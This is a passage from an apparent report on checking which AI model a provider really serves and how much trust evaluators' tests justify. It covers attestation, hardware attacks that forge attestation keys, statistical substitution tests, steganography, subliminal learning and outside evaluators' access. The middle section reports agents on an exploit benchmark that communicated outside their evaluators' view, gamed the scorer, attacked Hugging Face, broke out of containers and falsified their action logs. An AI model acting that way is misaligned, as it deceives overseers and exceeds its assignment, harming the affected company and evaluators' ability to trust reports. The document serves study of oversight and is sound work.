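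Proving only part of the calculation takes less time. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) divides a run into 47 pieces and fixes the results passed between them before choosing which pieces to prove. Proving two pieces that are always included and five chosen at random took 22% of the time needed to prove all 47. If the provider had altered one of the other 45 pieces, a single proof would have an 11% chance of catching it (5/45), and twenty independent proofs would have a 91% chance. Swapping the whole model would be easier to catch, because the weights wouldn't match the commitment in any piece the verifier chose.

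*Towards Verifiable AI* drops some of the cryptography. Its protocol commits to the model's activations in about 6 milliseconds, and a verifier can check a random selection of them in about 12. The guarantee therefore depends on the assumption that different models' activations can be told apart. Experiments support this assumption, but a determined cheat might find an exception.

### Statistical tests for substitution

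Attestation and proofs both require the provider's cooperation. An outsider who can only ask the model questions needs a statistical test, and these tests have improved since 2025. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish the text of quantized models from that of the originals, but the classifiers did no better than chance. Asking a model to identify itself didn't help either, because models rarely give their own size correctly and a system prompt can make them give another name.

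Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, use the claimed model to judge each answer. The auditor needs a copy of its weights, so the method suits open-weight models. For each token t, the surprisal sₜ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the claimed model gave to that token. Hₜ is the average surprisal the model would expect at that point, and σₜ² is the variance. The score for an answer is

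z = Σₜ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σₜσₜ²)

If the claimed model wrote the answer, z is usually close to zero. A provider that serves the claimed model at a higher temperature, which makes its word choices more random, will shift all the scores. The method therefore first finds the single temperature that best balances the batch's scores. It then counts the answers that still score above 3, because a substitute model that handles only some of the requests leaves a few answers out of line with the rest.

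An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each of 26 providers presumed honest. When a substitute answered 10% of the requests, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 experiments, with a median of 99%. But in one experiment with long answers, the test detected the previous release of the same model at most 7% of the time, even when that release answered a quarter of 400 requests.

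The test can also flag changes that don't involve the weights. With short answers, it passed providers serving heavily compressed weights but flagged 79% of audits of a provider that openly adds its own system prompt. With long answers, it flagged 99% of that provider's audits. An evaluator would want to know about both kinds of change, but she can't tell from the result which one occurred.

A provider could also recognize an auditor's questions and send only those to the real model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns of this and proposes a test meant to be harder to evade. When Mei and colleagues adapted that test and allowed for the full range of legitimate settings, it failed to detect 10% substitution with 200 requests. Any statistical test also covers only the period in which the auditor ran it. Zhang and colleagues note that a reseller could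 pass their own checks and switch models later.

Such checks can be much more sensitive if the provider shares more information. *DiFR* (2025) describes a method in which the provider reveals the random seed used to sample tokens, so that a checker can compare the output with the tokens the model should have produced. This method reliably detects misconfigured models using 5,000 to 10,000 tokens of output. If the provider shares compressed records of the activations, one token can be enough.

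| Method | What the checker relies on | Cost in recent work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE attestation | The chip and its manufacturer | Little or none, according to Omega's developers | Parts of the system may be outside the TEE |
| Full proof of inference | Cryptography and a commitment to the weights | About 0.02–0.9 seconds per token | Too slow for most services |
| Sampled proof | The same, plus random selection | 22% of the full proving time in one experiment | A single proof can miss a small change |
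| Check with a shared seed | The provider's cooperation and a copy of the model | 5,000–10,000 tokens | Judges a batch, not each answer |
| Test of text alone | A copy of the claimed model's weights | 200 requests, under $0.16 | Can miss a close substitute |

### Two dimensions of access

The trust ceiling C from the earlier calculations applies to the system that the evaluator tested. To apply her result to the system in use, she needs the match probability, a, which is the probability that the two are the same. Let s be the probability that a substitute, if there is one, is free of the hidden behavior. If the chance of substitution doesn't depend on whether the tested system has the behavior, her confidence in the system in use is

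aC + (1 − a)s

She has tested no substitute, so the cautious choice is s = 0. Her confidence is then at least aC. The next table uses the same illustrative detection powers as before, with a 5% prior. It assumes that a is 0.97 without attestation and 0.999 with it.

| Testing | C | Without attestation (a = 0.97) | With attestation (a = 0.999) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box (d = 0.4) | 96.9% | 94.0% | 96.8% |
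| Gray-box, with undistorted reasoning text (d = 0.61) | 98.0% | 95.0% | 97.9% |
| White-box (d = 0.9) | 99.5% | 96.5% | 99.4% |

Attested black-box testing comes out slightly ahead of white-box testing without attestation, by 96.8% to 96.5%. The order would reverse if the evaluator already had good reason to put a above about 0.974. Attestation is therefore a second dimension of access, with no fixed rank above or below white-box access.

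Neither attestation nor testing can make up for a lack of the other, because aC can't exceed either a or C. With a at 0.97, even perfect testing would guarantee no more than 97%. Perfect attestation of an untested system would leave the evaluator at her prior of 95%.

Setting s to zero is too pessimistic for many real substitutes. If the company is only swapping in a compressed copy to save money, the copy is probably about as trustworthy as the original. Suppose the evaluator thinks a substitute has a 95% chance of being sound, the same as for any untested model. White-box testing without attestation then justifies 99.3% confidence, compared with 96.9% for attested black-box testing. In this example, white-box testing justifies more confidence whenever s is above about 12%. Setting s to zero makes more sense when the company has a motive to hide a worse model, for instance if the version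 it wants to sell would have failed the evaluation.

Passing a statistical test can also raise a. If an evaluator starts at 0.97 and the provider passes a test that detects 99% of substitutions, with few false alarms, a rises above 0.999. If the substitute is the one that API-TAIL caught at most 7% of the time, a pass raises a only to about 0.972. The evaluator can't know which substitute a dishonest provider would choose, and a provider that knows the test would choose the one that is harder to detect.

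The 0.999 figure for attestation is also an assumption. It depends on the manufacturer protecting its keys and on the TEE not leaking secrets, and Bodea and colleagues exclude physical and side-channel attacks from Omega's threat model. Someone who extracted a server's signing key could produce a valid report for a model the server had never run.

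## Side channels and what they do to attested trust

In 2025, researchers extracted signing keys of this kind from servers that attestation rated as fully up to date. They used side channels, which are unintended paths by which information leaves a system. The term also covers leaks of users' data through the timing and size of encrypted messages, and some people stretch it to include unmonitored communication between AI agents. These problems need separate treatment because a leaked key lowers the match probability a, unmonitored communication lowers the detection power d, and a traffic leak may change neither.

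### Three attacks on protected hardware

The Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail attacks became public within about a month in autumn 2025. All three required physical access to the server. They affected Intel's SGX, which protects selected parts of a program, and Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which protect whole virtual machines.

| Attack | Products affected | What failed | Cost of equipment |
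|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Mainly integrity; the attackers could read and change memory that SGX protects | Under €50 |
| WireTap | Intel SGX | Mainly confidentiality, including the key that signs attestation reports | Under $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, and indirectly NVIDIA Confidential Computing | Confidentiality, and with it the reliability of attestation | Under $1,000 |

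The Hacker News (2025) distinguishes WireTap's effect on confidentiality from Battering RAM's effect on integrity. Neither team could test TDX, because their equipment worked only with an older type of memory. TEE.fail did so a few weeks later. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, report extracting Intel keys and then running GPU workloads with no TEE protection while still passing NVIDIA's attestation. One of the applications they compromised was a chat interface for a language model. Earlier work had estimated that such equipment cost around $170,000. When the attack became public, The Hacker News reported no evidence that anyone had used it outside the laboratory.

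The chipmakers did not dispute the results. Intel replied to the first two attacks that its memory encryption had never promised full protection against someone with physical access, as it had stated in 2021. It declined to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalog of security flaws. It recommended an integrity feature on its newer processors as additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM, but did not say the feature would help against WireTap. Intel kept this position in its *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations because it, too, considers physical attacks out of scope.

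The weakness comes from a design choice. Chuang and colleagues explain that server processors use a simpler form of memory encryption than Intel's earlier PC chips did, which helped raise the amount of protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. Intel has indicated that an update can't change this in existing processors. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a trend toward TEEs that add very little overhead but give up resistance to physical attack, so customers have to trust cloud providers to guard the machines.

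That trade-off may be reasonable for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud company and mainly fears hackers, but it suits AI attestation less well. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes a TEE as separating who runs the chip, who secures it and who controls the data. In the earlier example, the hospital wants attestation so that it doesn't have to take the AI company's word for which model is running. If the company owns the servers, the hospital is checking on a party that has the physical access these attacks require.

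Physical access isn't always necessary. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used software alone to extract the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first to support SEV-SNP, derive their signing keys. The attack requires full control of the server's software and firmware, which the server's operator normally has. With the secret, the attacker can forge valid reports for any firmware version. AMD can't call this attack out of scope on the grounds it gave for TEE.fail, because SEV-SNP is meant to protect customers from malicious software on the host. The result applies to one processor generation, so a verifier needs to know which chip signed a report.

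### Why a leaked key is worse than leaked data

If someone reads patient records from a server's memory, the harm is serious but limited to the data the server held. The hospital's evidence about the model is still as good as before, whereas a leaked signing key undermines that evidence.

Suppose the company has the key from one of its servers and runs an untested model on another machine, with no TEE. It can use the key to sign the verifier's nonce together with the hashes of the model that the evaluator tested. Every check then succeeds, and the verifier wrongly confirms that the hospital is using the tested model inside a TEE.

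Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, points out that each SGX processor has its own key, so a leak compromises the identity of only one processor. But a verifier can't tell whether a report was signed with a compromised key. One successful attack can therefore produce any number of false reports, and every honest operator's reports become a little less convincing.

The effect on a follows from Bayes' theorem. Let a₀ be the match probability before attestation, and let k be the probability that a provider who has substituted a model can also forge a valid report. If honest providers always pass, then after a valid report

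a = a₀ / [a₀ + (1 − a₀)k]

With a₀ still at 0.97, the earlier value of 0.999 for a implies that k is about 3%. If k rises to two-thirds, a falls to 0.98. If every dishonest provider could forge reports, k would be 1 and a would stay at 0.97, so attestation would add nothing.

In the running example, if a falls from 0.999 to 0.98, white-box confidence in the system in use falls from 99.4% to 97.5%, even though the tests are just as good. More tests wouldn't make up the difference. These figures assume the worst about any substitute, which is reasonable here because forging a report takes deliberate effort.

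An operator might also leave the genuine key alone and change the model after the server has measured it. Battering RAM could write to protected memory, so the same kind of attack could in principle make a true report out of date. This also lowers a.

Leaked data can lower d in one situation, when the evaluator runs her tests inside a TEE, as *Attestable Audits* proposes. A developer that could read the questions could train its next model to pass them, and the evaluator would have no reason to suspect it.

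### Timing and traffic

Encryption hides what a message contains but not when it travels or, in many cases, how long it is. Many AI services send each answer to the user as the model writes it, so someone watching the connection between the hospital and the assistant might learn roughly how long each answer is and how quickly the model produced it. If answers about one disease tend to have a recognizable length or timing, the observer could work out what a patient asked about. Forough and colleagues include timing among the signals that a resistant system must not leak, and they list leakage during text generation as an open problem for confidential computing.

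This harms privacy, but it need not change anyone's confidence in the model's behavior. The same weights produce the same answers whether or not somebody is timing them, so a and d do not change. There are two exceptions. If timing exposes a signing key, the leak counts as a hardware leak, with the consequences described above. If the claim under test is that the service keeps conversations private, the leak refutes it. An evaluator can look for such a leak without any access to the model by recording the encrypted traffic of her own conversations.

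### Hidden messages and inherited traits

A side channel leaks information whether or not anyone intends it to. In a covert channel, a sender deliberately communicates through a route the system's designers didn't intend for communication. The route can be a shared file, the timing of requests, or innocent-looking text. Hiding a message in ordinary text or other data is called steganography.

A model needs very little freedom in its wording to send a hidden message. If it can choose between two equally natural words at 100 places in a report, the choices can carry 100 bits, or about 12 characters at 8 bits each. A human reviewer would see a normal report. However, the receiving model needs to know the code, and the writer needs the skill to use it without spoiling the text. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, described earlier, found no sign that it could hide long reasoning inside unrelated text.

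In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found a stranger way for information to pass between models, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarizes the setup. Researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to have a trait such as an obsession with cats. The teacher then writes something unrelated to the trait, such as continuations of number sequences, and the researchers fine-tune a second model, the student, on that output. The student sometimes acquires the obsession too, and when asked for its favorite animal, it may answer "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

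The effect depends on which models are used, and may also depend on how they are trained. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably when they fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-class models through OpenAI's interface, and they also showed it in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. They saw it when teacher and student shared a base model but not when they started from different ones. Schrodi and colleagues later found it in Google's Gemma-3-4B-it. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its interface fine-tunes models, which makes the results obtained through it hard to explain. The title of the 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a common technique that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. If that is right, other kinds of training may carry less risk.

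Subliminal learning can pass traits from a teacher model to a student without either model intending to communicate, so it isn't a covert channel in the strict sense. It makes searching the training data, which looked useful against sleeper agents, less effective, because an evaluator could read every number in the student's training set and find nothing wrong. A provenance record protects her better. It identifies which model wrote the data, so she can test that teacher for traits the student might have inherited.

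### The message board of July 2026

AI agents have communicated outside their evaluators' view on a large scale at least once, and they did so in readable text. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to exploit software flaws. OpenAI intended to isolate the agents from one another, but some noticed traces of others in a shared software service, and one set up a message board there. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the board between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

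METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the attack with a researcher from Redwood Research. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark, and they wanted a general way to fool the automated scorer. The attack seems to have grown out of that effort, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon joined, even though agents recognized that it was outside their assignment.

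An evaluator who tested these agents one at a time would almost certainly have missed this behavior, because it depended on the presence of other agents. METR judges that the group reached milestones that even long-running agents of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone, so tests of single agents would also have underestimated what the models could do. Once agents began sharing discoveries, the runs were no longer independent, so applying the rule of three to all 1,200 would greatly overstate the evidence they provide.

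To see the effect on the ceiling, suppose that white-box tools catch only 30% of the hidden behaviors that depend on communication outside the evaluator's view, but 90% of the others. If a third of hidden behaviors depend on such communication, d falls from 0.9 to 0.7. The table combines this drop with the fall in a, again assuming a 5% prior.

| | a = 0.999 | a = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| All communication in view (d = 0.9) | 99.4% | 97.5% |
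| Some communication out of view (d = 0.7) | 98.3% | 96.5% |

With both problems, attested white-box testing justifies about as much confidence as white-box testing without attestation did before.

Attestation would not have exposed the message board, since the agents could have been running the models OpenAI had approved. Some agents later broke out of their containers, the software compartments meant to confine them, and replaced part of the system that carried out their commands. Attestation might have missed this too, because measurements taken when that system started would still have matched. For a claim about the whole system and not only the model, the agents had lowered *a* as well.

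An evaluator who read a few agents' reasoning would probably have found the message board within hours, because the agents tried to falsify the record of their actions but showed little interest in disguising their thoughts. One wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". The incident therefore lowers d most for evaluators who see only outputs, but it could lower d for everyone if future agents learn to keep such discoveries out of their reasoning.

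### Proving who holds the machine

Ordinary attestation doesn't show where a machine is or who guards it. Since the 2025 attacks, several projects have tried to add evidence of physical custody. Chuang and colleagues describe checking that a server is in a secure cloud facility or, more strictly, that its processor is on a list of individual processors known to be in safe places.

*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes a simple version. Each processor has a unique identifier, which appears in its attestation report or in the manufacturer's certificates. The organization that guards the machine signs a certificate for that identifier, and the verifier checks that the two identifiers match. In tests on Intel hardware, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds. The check also stops an attacker who steals a key from a machine at home and pretends that the machine is in a data center, because the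 manufacturer's certificate ties the stolen key to the home machine's processor.

Sakurai leaves out attackers who can reach the organization's own machines. KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop Battering RAM, mentions data center maintenance staff and government surveillance as possible routes for that attack, and says it leaves no trace. If the AI company both owns the servers and signs the certificates, the hospital learns only that the company vouches for itself. Custody raises *a* most when an independent organization holds the machines and has no stake in which model they run. But it does little against Shen and Qin's attack if the custodian controls the server's firmware.

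### Withdrawing trust from a compromised machine

Revocation is a notice to verifiers to stop accepting a machine or its key. When Intel fixes a flaw in the trusted part of a system, it starts a recovery process so that attestation can show who has installed the fix. According to Intel's *Platform Security Guidance*, all relevant parties have to deploy the updates. The process can't fix memory encryption that updates can't change, and nobody can revoke a key without knowing it has leaked.

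AMD derives a new key for each firmware version so that an attacker who breaks old firmware can't sign reports as new firmware. Shen and Qin extracted the secret from which all of these keys are derived, so installing newer firmware on an affected Milan processor would not by itself make its reports trustworthy again.

Organizations that sign custody certificates can withdraw them without waiting for the chipmaker, which Sakurai counts as an advantage. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) proposes a similar certificate for Intel hardware but does not build a revocation channel into the exchange. The only built-in limit on an outdated certificate is its expiry date, which Intel's software sets five years ahead by default, although the draft recommends shorter periods. With that default, a server that changed owners in the first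 year could keep its previous owner's endorsement for four more years.

### Independent roots of trust

A root of trust is a component or organization that a verifier has to trust without proof. Chuang and colleagues found that SGX and TDX attestation both rely on a single Intel-signed component, so one key was enough to defeat both. A verifier could require evidence from several roots, such as the processor, a separate security chip and a custody registry. The Proof of Cloud Alliance runs a custody registry that several organizations maintain jointly, and adding a machine takes a majority vote.

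The benefit of adding roots of trust depends on whether the same attacker can defeat them all. Suppose a dishonest company has a two-thirds chance of forging each of two kinds of evidence. If the chances are independent, k falls to four-ninths, a rises from 0.98 to 0.986, and white-box confidence rises from 97.5% to 98.1%. If the same physical access defeats both, the second root adds nothing. In TEE.fail, for example, Chuang and colleagues presented an attestation from a different computer's GPU as their own, so NVIDIA's attestation was not an independent check on Intel's. More roots also bring more weaknesses. Sakurai notes that separate security chips have had flaws that attackers could exploit without physical access.

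The statistical tests and proofs of inference described earlier don't depend on a chipmaker's keys, so they can fail for different reasons than attestation does. A provider with a stolen key would still have to serve a model whose answers pass the statistical tests. Even a modest test is therefore worth running alongside attestation, especially at random times.

### Wider logging

To detect communication between agents, an evaluator needs records that the agents can't alter, covering every resource they share, including package stores, caches and temporary files. METR found that about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it examined contained false entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. All the examples it saw were small tests, but it couldn't rule out more sophisticated ones. Its data was also missing some communication and activity.

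Complete logs would be hard to review. METR's team had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, and spent roughly $400,000 in computing credits on six days of work. Its automated search for falsified commands missed several cases that the investigators found in other ways. If a company logs more without reviewing more, it gains evidence for a later investigation but does little to raise d before release.

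Logs also record only the messages agents send, which may not be enough to work out what those messages mean. In the subliminal learning experiments, a complete log would have contained every number the teacher wrote, but an evaluator would still have had to question the teacher or the student to discover the preference for cats.

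## The access evaluators get and the case for and against deeper access

An evaluator can search logs or training data only if the company that holds them agrees. Outside evaluators of the leading models have had to negotiate for access and have often had little time. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. About a year later, Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began agreeing to let a few evaluators work inside the companies for weeks or months.

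### What evaluators received in 2026

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show what an evaluator can learn from documents. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the evidence on the February 2026 report included five passages omitted from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. For a review of a 2025 report, METR also interviewed key employees.

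This was outside-the-box information, and it was enough for METR to find fault with Anthropic's argument. In May, METR (2026) publicly concluded that the section on automated research did not adequately support its own conclusion. One problem was a survey about the use of Anthropic's models, which METR thought revealed little about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, wording and coarse questions. METR could judge Anthropic's reasoning from documents, but could not have learned from them how the models would behave.

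METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a broader pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents that these companies use internally. It says that, except where the report notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Without such a statement, readers can't tell whether a company removed a trivial detail or the main evidence.

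Longer access to a working system can reveal faults that documents would not. In October, METR announced the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research attacked the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. The two found several new vulnerabilities.

### What the EU code asks for

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to evaluate general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and its code of practice sets out how signatories should do so. The code treats a company's own evaluators and outside evaluators separately. According to Apollo Research, Appendix 3.4 entitles in-house teams to "adequate access", which covers reasoning text and, as appropriate, activations, gradients and logits.

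The code promises independent outside evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", as quoted in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the British defense institute RUSI. This includes access to internal parts of the model and to versions without safeguards, but again only where appropriate. Charnock and colleagues noted that "appropriate" can mean anything from best practice to "more innovative" methods. Two companies could therefore give outsiders very different access and both claim to have met the code.

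Other provisions affect access indirectly. Apollo Research points out that companies must use methods that minimize the risk of a model deceiving its evaluators. They must also leave a safety margin for the limits of their assessments when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. A company that allows only shallow testing should therefore need a wider margin, although the code gives no figures for this.

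The European Commission's powers to enforce the Act's rules on these models began in August 2026. In May, Apollo Research had suggested that governments issue guidelines on what counts as state-of-the-art access. Access expanded that autumn mainly through voluntary pledges by American companies.

### The pledges of September 2026

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company with employee-level access. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Agreeing on terms was difficult. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* says both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared findings would reveal trade secrets.

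Anthropic announced on October 15 that six METR employees had begun working with its internal systems. OpenAI made a similar announcement on November 16. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies model behavior) and Goodfire, which studies models' internals.

Two of the four have published their terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a study of whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds details of the access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

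| Evaluator | Access | Main limits | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic (Reuters) | Six people; company hardware, office space and internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's risk assessment teams have | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No veto on findings; narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months; relevant code and datasets, training runs with available reasoning text, queries to unfinished versions of models | Only agreed claims, models and periods; only employees OpenAI has authorized | Its own conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the supporting evidence |
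| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, raw reasoning text, selected tests and many past transcripts | OpenAI decides on requests for more | Editorial control, subject to redactions; no results on internal-only models |

METR will also conduct separate assessments of alignment and monitoring at OpenAI, both focused on the company's largest reinforcement learning run. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire will analyze models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish its findings.

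By its own account, Anthropic has nearly kept its promise with one evaluator. The ban on seeing the model's architecture could make probes harder to design. Anthropic's other partnerships are at an early stage, with narrower access and fewer rights to publish.

OpenAI has not yet kept its promise. Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of evaluators and the questions they will study, but he also concludes that OpenAI has not yet kept the promise. He notes that OpenAI presented the program as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, the voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September, and did not mention Altman's stronger promise.

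Critics quoted in Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* object most to the limits on contact with staff. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

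An approved list matters because staff often know about problems that no document records. Dismissals may also discourage staff from speaking, even when the rules allow it. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for violating its policies on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

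An evaluator with excellent access may still be reluctant to report what it finds if it has a large contract at stake. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, which will cover only computing, equipment and workspace. Anthropic will pay Accenture, the first embedded evaluator it named, for its work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

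### How redactions lower a reader's ceiling

A customer or regulator learns only what the evaluator publishes, so restrictions on publication limit how far readers can trust the system. Suppose testing has a 90% chance of exposing a hidden behavior, but the company would keep 30% of such findings out of the public report. The chance that the report would reveal the behavior is then 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%. If the behavior had a 5% prior probability, an evaluator who finds nothing can be at most 99.5% confident that it is absent, while someone who reads a clean report can be at most 98.1% confident.

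Transluce can't publish any results about an internal-only model, so even thorough testing can't raise the public's confidence in that model. But the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings and can rely on them.

Evaluators can undo some of the damage by describing the restrictions. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI approved or declined and how those decisions affected Transluce's conclusions. Apollo Research has a similar right, which it calls "meta-transparency". If the evaluators would always disclose that a redaction had changed their conclusion, a reader who sees no such warning can go back to using 0.9. If there is a warning, the reader knows that the published evidence is incomplete but may not know whether the missing part is favorable.

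Delaying publication has a similar effect temporarily. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before findings are published. This is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could use, but customers may meanwhile be relying on a system that its evaluators already know is faulty.

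### The argument for tying confidence to access

The case for deeper access can be set out in four steps:

1. Some claims about AI systems are so serious that nobody should act on them without high confidence.
2. Evidence from shallow access can't justify that much confidence.
3. No other evidence or safeguard makes up the difference.
4. Therefore the company must either give deeper access or make a weaker claim.

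A company may want to claim that its model has no hidden tendency to deceive its operators. Tests that give evaluators only the model's outputs and reasoning text might not support that claim. The company could then say only that evaluators saw no deception in 3,000 trials and that the model often suspected it was being tested. Apollo Research similarly declined to treat Astra's low rates of misbehavior as substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

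The company can't tell from the argument which option to take. To justify deeper access, the argument's supporters must also show that it would raise detection power and that the gain would outweigh the drawbacks. People who oppose or qualify the argument disagree with different parts of it.

*Position* (2026) argues that behavioral assurance can't verify the safety claims that governance now demands. Of the seven governance instruments it examines, it classes at least two, Singapore's framework and the OECD's recommendation on AI, as relying on behavioral access. It proposes adding the study of models' internals to existing voluntary arrangements, without new institutions or near-term legal mandates.

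### Access parity

Apollo Research and AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, go further in a joint proposal from May 2026. They want outside evaluators to get at least raw reasoning text, activations, the relevant tools, models with fewer safeguards and the ability to fine-tune. They also propose *access parity*: if a company's own evaluators relied on some form of access, outside evaluators should get something that works equally well, unless the company can show that the outsiders don't need it or that an alternative is as good.

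Anthropic's steering experiments, described earlier, provide the clearest argument for parity. An outside evaluator who can't repeat them has to take Anthropic's word for how much evaluation awareness affected its models' behavior. Under parity, she would get an interface that applies the same steering and could run her own scenarios through it without receiving the model weights.

Parity also avoids a long dispute over what access is sufficient in general. A company that thought it needed activations to assess deception can't easily claim that outsiders can do it without them. But the rule gives outsiders only the access the company's own teams used. The proposed minimum is important because a company that never examined its model's internals would otherwise owe outsiders no access to them, and one that wanted to keep outsiders away might do less internal testing.

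Apollo Research and AVERI say evaluators must assume that evaluation awareness is always present and always affects black-box results. This overstates the evidence, because in the experiments on o3 and Mythos Preview the awareness hid only part of the misbehavior. The assumption is easier to defend as a precaution for claims about loss of control, where a mistaken pass could do great harm. Apollo Research has experience with evaluations of this kind, but it also earns its income from them, so it has a financial interest in the answer.

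In AuditBench, white-box tools added almost nothing on average. That gives less reason to expect deeper access to improve detection soon, but it doesn't count against parity itself.

### The case for licensing the use

*The Open-Box Fallacy*, an anonymous submission to the 2026 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, disputes the claim that nothing else can make up for missing evidence. It argues that permission to deploy an AI system should depend more on how people will use and supervise it than on understanding its internal mechanisms.

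The paper's main analogy is to surgeons. A hospital relies on examinations, supervised practice, records of outcomes, liability and the power to withdraw a surgeon's license, and doesn't need a theory of her cognition before letting her operate. The paper also argues that ability varies too much between similar tasks for anyone to approve a model in general. In one experiment it cites, consultants who used AI did better on many tasks, but on one complex managerial task they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution than consultants who didn't use it.

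The proposed alternative checks six properties of each use. The use must have a defined scope, outputs that someone can check independently, monitoring, a responsible party, a way for affected people to appeal, and a procedure for withdrawing the system. If vᵢ is 1 when property i is present and documented, and 0 otherwise, then

VC = min(v₁, v₂, …, v₆)

and a result of 0 withholds permission. As with the rule of taking the lower of score and ceiling, strength in one place can't offset a gap in another.

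This standard is demanding. The paper rates existing oversight in medicine, credit, employment, autonomous systems and criminal justice, and gives all five a low mark on at least one property. For example, only 62 of 692 AI medical devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (9%) had a prospective study for surveillance after release. This also weakens the surgeon analogy a little, because the institutions that are supposed to make up for limited understanding often don't do the monitoring.

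The earlier refund example shows where the paper is right. Black-box testing left a risk of at least 3.1%, which was too high with a possible loss of 1,000 units. If monitoring and quick withdrawal cut that loss to 200, the company benefits on average at any risk below 5%. The same black-box evidence is then enough, even though nobody has learned anything more about the model.

Withdrawing a system's permission after it misbehaves works only if someone notices the behavior and can still limit the harm. Apollo Research is concerned with loss of control, which it defines as a situation where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, so withdrawing permission afterward would achieve little. The analogy with surgeons also depends on long experience of how surgeons fail. Another difference is that one surgeon's secret intentions don't appear in thousands of others at once, whereas copies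 of a model share the same weights and therefore the same hidden behavior.

*The Open-Box Fallacy* accepts part of this, granting that inspecting a model's internals is plausibly the most direct way to detect deceptive objectives, and that such evidence is necessary where no other signal is reliable. It then argues that understanding a model doesn't bring control over it, citing a clinical study with a 53-point gap between how well a model's activations revealed a hazard and how well its outputs reflected it. The gap is a good reason to doubt that researchers can repair a model by inspecting it. But it also supports deeper access for evaluators, because the activations contained information about the hazard that the outputs did not show.

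The two sides are also responding to somewhat different demands. The paper opposes making an explanation of the model's mechanisms the decisive condition for deployment. Apollo Research and AVERI ask for access so that evaluators can run better tests, and an evaluator can catch a fault with a probe without being able to explain the whole model. The paper's approach could justify deployment when evaluators have only shallow access, provided the use is narrow and errors are reversible. But its own concession largely supports the deeper access Apollo Research wants when the claim is that a widely used model has no deceptive objective.

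### Theft and secrecy

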